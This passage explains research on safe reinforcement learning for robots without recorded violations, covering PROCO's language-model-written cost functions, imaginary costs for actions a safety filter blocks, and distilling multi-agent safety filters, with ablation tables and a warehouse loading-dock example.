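FISOR alone had more than twice the safety cost of plain imitation. Its critic was trained without evidence of danger, so the policy pursued reward into places that the recorded drivers mostly avoided.

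Xue and colleagues define the problem as reaching zero cost, but a policy counted as "safe" in this table can still incur some. A score of 1 stands for ten units of cost per episode, so an average of 0.60 means six. FISOR with PROCO reached a cost score of 0.00 on only two tasks. On seven of the 15 tasks within the limit, its reward was below 0.10, so those robots earned little more reward than the worst recording.

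PROCO also made a few policies less safe. For the two-legged robot with a speed limit, the cost rose from 0.00 to 2.08 with LSPC and from 0.39 to 2.83 with CAPS. These results are consistent with the proof, which concerns the critic's estimates at recorded states. A policy's violations also depend on how well it imitates and which states its errors lead to.

Xue and colleagues then removed parts of PROCO, using the version with FISOR:

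| Version | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| No dynamics model | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 of 17 |
| Recorded states not relabelled | 0.17 | 1.01 | 9 of 17 |
| No instruction to be strict | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 of 17 |
| No checks against real data | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 of 17 |
| No noise in imagined actions | 0.14 | 0.86 | 10 of 17 |
| Imagined steps also train the policy and reward estimates | 0.05 | 0.58 | 13 of 17 |

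Most of the benefit came from writing down a strict rule and marking the recorded states that came too close to breaking it. The version without a dynamics model did only this, and it lowered FISOR's cost from 10.70 to 1.27, which is 93% of the full reduction. Adding imagined violations produced the rest of the reduction and brought eight more tasks within the limit.

This may partly reflect how the researchers made the dataset. They removed the violations from recordings of agents that often committed them, which probably left many near-violations for the strict function to flag. Recordings of careful drivers would contain fewer near-violations, so the dynamics model might matter more there.

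The average cost depended somewhat on the language model. It was almost the same with OpenAI's o4-mini, which produced the main results, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was 0.97 with DeepSeek R1. All three models date from 2025, and current models would probably need fewer corrections.

### What real violations would add

To check PROCO's critic, Xue and colleagues compared it with a reference critic trained with FISOR on many real violations. PROCO's critic almost never classified a state as safe when the reference critic classified it as unsafe. The reference critic is also a learned model, so this agreement doesn't prove that either was right. In a separate task, a four-legged robot had to run in a circle without crossing boundaries on either side. PROCO caused no violations and performed about as well as the version with real violations.

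Across more tasks, the lack of real violations appears to reduce reward substantially. Zheng and colleagues trained FISOR on complete recordings for nine of the 17 tasks, and it averaged a reward of 0.30 and a cost of 0.35. PROCO averaged 0.15 and 0.36 on the same nine tasks, so it was about as safe but earned half the reward. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. PROCO's method also doesn't explain every low score, since FISOR earned almost nothing on the two tasks where a car must press buttons, even with real violations.

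Even when the researchers restored 10% of the benchmark's unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was still about 7, compared with about 0.75 for PROCO. The choice became a trade-off only with all the unsafe data, when FISOR earned more reward and PROCO was safer. PROCO's cost rose moderately as they added violations, probably because its policy imitates the recordings and began to copy some unsafe actions. ChauffeurNet's designers had reduced the weight of their staged examples to avoid the same problem.

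### A written rule for the loading dock

For the warehouse, the operators could add "never drive over an edge" to the rule about shelves. The function can apply this only if the robot's state includes its position on a map or its distance from the edge. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when a rule depends on something that cannot be determined from the state. It also does not work with camera images, because current vision-language models could not write an accurate enough cost function for them and would be too expensive to run on every image.

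The checks against real data are less useful at the dock. The warehouse has 20 violations instead of 100, and all 20 are shelf collisions. A function that flags all of them could still miss as many as 14% of shelf collisions, at 95% confidence. A function with the wrong coordinates for the dock would pass as easily as one with the right coordinates.

The test on safe states has the same gap. The function must flag between 998 and 2,994 of the 9,980 safe states, which helps set the margin around shelves. But no recorded state shows the dock, so margins of ten centimetres and one metre around its edge could both flag zero recorded states. Somebody has to choose the dock margin using knowledge of the robot's brakes.

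Imagining one step would not help much either, because it reaches only places one step from the recordings, so the critic would never train on an imagined fall unless the drivers had passed very close to the edge. The cost function still works on the dock, so a planner that applied it to every point of a planned route would reject the shortcut. An engineer could write that function by hand, and Xue and colleagues say that a human expert could replace the language model in their system too.

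### Learning from the actions a filter blocks

A known safety rule can also supply labels while an agent learns by acting. If a safety filter replaces every dangerous action, the agent never experiences a violation and may not learn to avoid violations on its own. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an imaginary cost, which measures the violation the blocked action would have caused.

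Their filter uses a safety index φ, which is positive when the robot is too close to an obstacle or approaching it too fast. If the policy proposes action a and the filter replaces it with a*, a simulator f predicts the result of each:

imaginary cost = φ(f(s, a)) − φ(f(s, a*)).

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a shelf, and ignore its speed. The proposed action would leave it 0.3 metres away, so φ would be 0.2. The corrected action leaves it 0.6 metres away, so φ is −0.1. The imaginary cost is the difference, 0.3, although the robot never came too close.

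Some earlier methods instead penalized the size of the filter's correction, which is a poor measure of danger because a slight turn of the wheel can prevent a serious collision. In a test with a simple robot and four hazards, the imaginary cost led to a lower violation rate than a penalty on the size of the correction.

Sun and colleagues train the policy to keep the highest imaginary cost in each episode at or below zero. Their agents committed no violations in training. When the researchers switched off the filter for 10,000 test steps after each round of training, the average cost per episode came close to zero. Removing the filter changes nothing if it never has to change an action. The proof covers policies that meet this condition on every trajectory, not just on average. The method also assumes an exact simulator, and the filter's guarantee assumes that only one obstacle at a time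 is close enough to matter.

The agent still learns the imaginary cost of blocked actions only in states that the filter allowed it to reach. Without the filter, a small mistake can bring the robot closer to a shelf than it ever came in training, and it has no experience of what to do there.

### Asking a filter about states nobody visits

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) fill this gap by creating the missing states. They train teams of robots with a shared filter but want to remove it afterwards, because it needs every robot's position and takes longer to compute as the team grows. For 20 robots, each correction takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between two actions, while a trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

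During training, a program creates states in which a simulated robot is within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and heading towards it. The program takes the action that a simple goal-seeking controller would choose, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected action. These made-up states supply 40% of the examples for this imitation training, and the rest are recorded states, some slightly altered. The filter needs only the robots' positions and speeds, so the robots do not have to act in the made-up states, even in simulation.

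The researchers call this off-support safety-filter distillation. They tested the trained policies with three robots and four obstacles, as in training, and then with 16 robots and two obstacles, both times without the filter. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision and the share of robots that reached their goals.

| Training | 3 robots: collisions | 3 robots: goals | 16 robots: collisions | 16 robots: goals |
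|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded safe actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Both | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Recorded safe actions were not enough, especially in larger teams, where robots came close to each other in ways the recordings did not show. Learning from reward as well as from the filter helped more of the 16 robots reach their goals but caused more collisions.

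Robots with limited sensing range had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six training conditions. By the 3/n rule, their collision rate in those conditions is probably below 0.17% per episode. In tests with three and five real drones, 17 of 18 flights ended without contact. In the other, two drones touched in a narrow gap between obstacles.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small imitation errors do not build up. Their filter lets a robot approach an obstacle at no more than α times the remaining gap per second. If the policy exceeds this speed by at most ν, the robot intrudes on its safety margin by at most ν/α. With α = 3 and an excess of 0.15 metres per second, the intrusion is at most 5 cm, which is within the 7.5 cm margin. This calculation applies to robots that can change speed instantly. For robots with momentum, the corresponding bound can be as large as most of the margin,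 so they relied on tests.

The bound on the probability of a collision assumes that the robots visit no kind of state more than C times as often as it occurs in the distillation examples. The bound on the warehouse's violation rate failed at the dock because no such constant existed. In distillation, however, engineers choose the examples, so they could place a simulated robot at the edge of the dock as often as they liked.

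They would still have to include the drop in the filter. A filter that covers only shelves, walls and other robots would leave the controller's action unchanged at the edge, and the policy would learn to drive over it.
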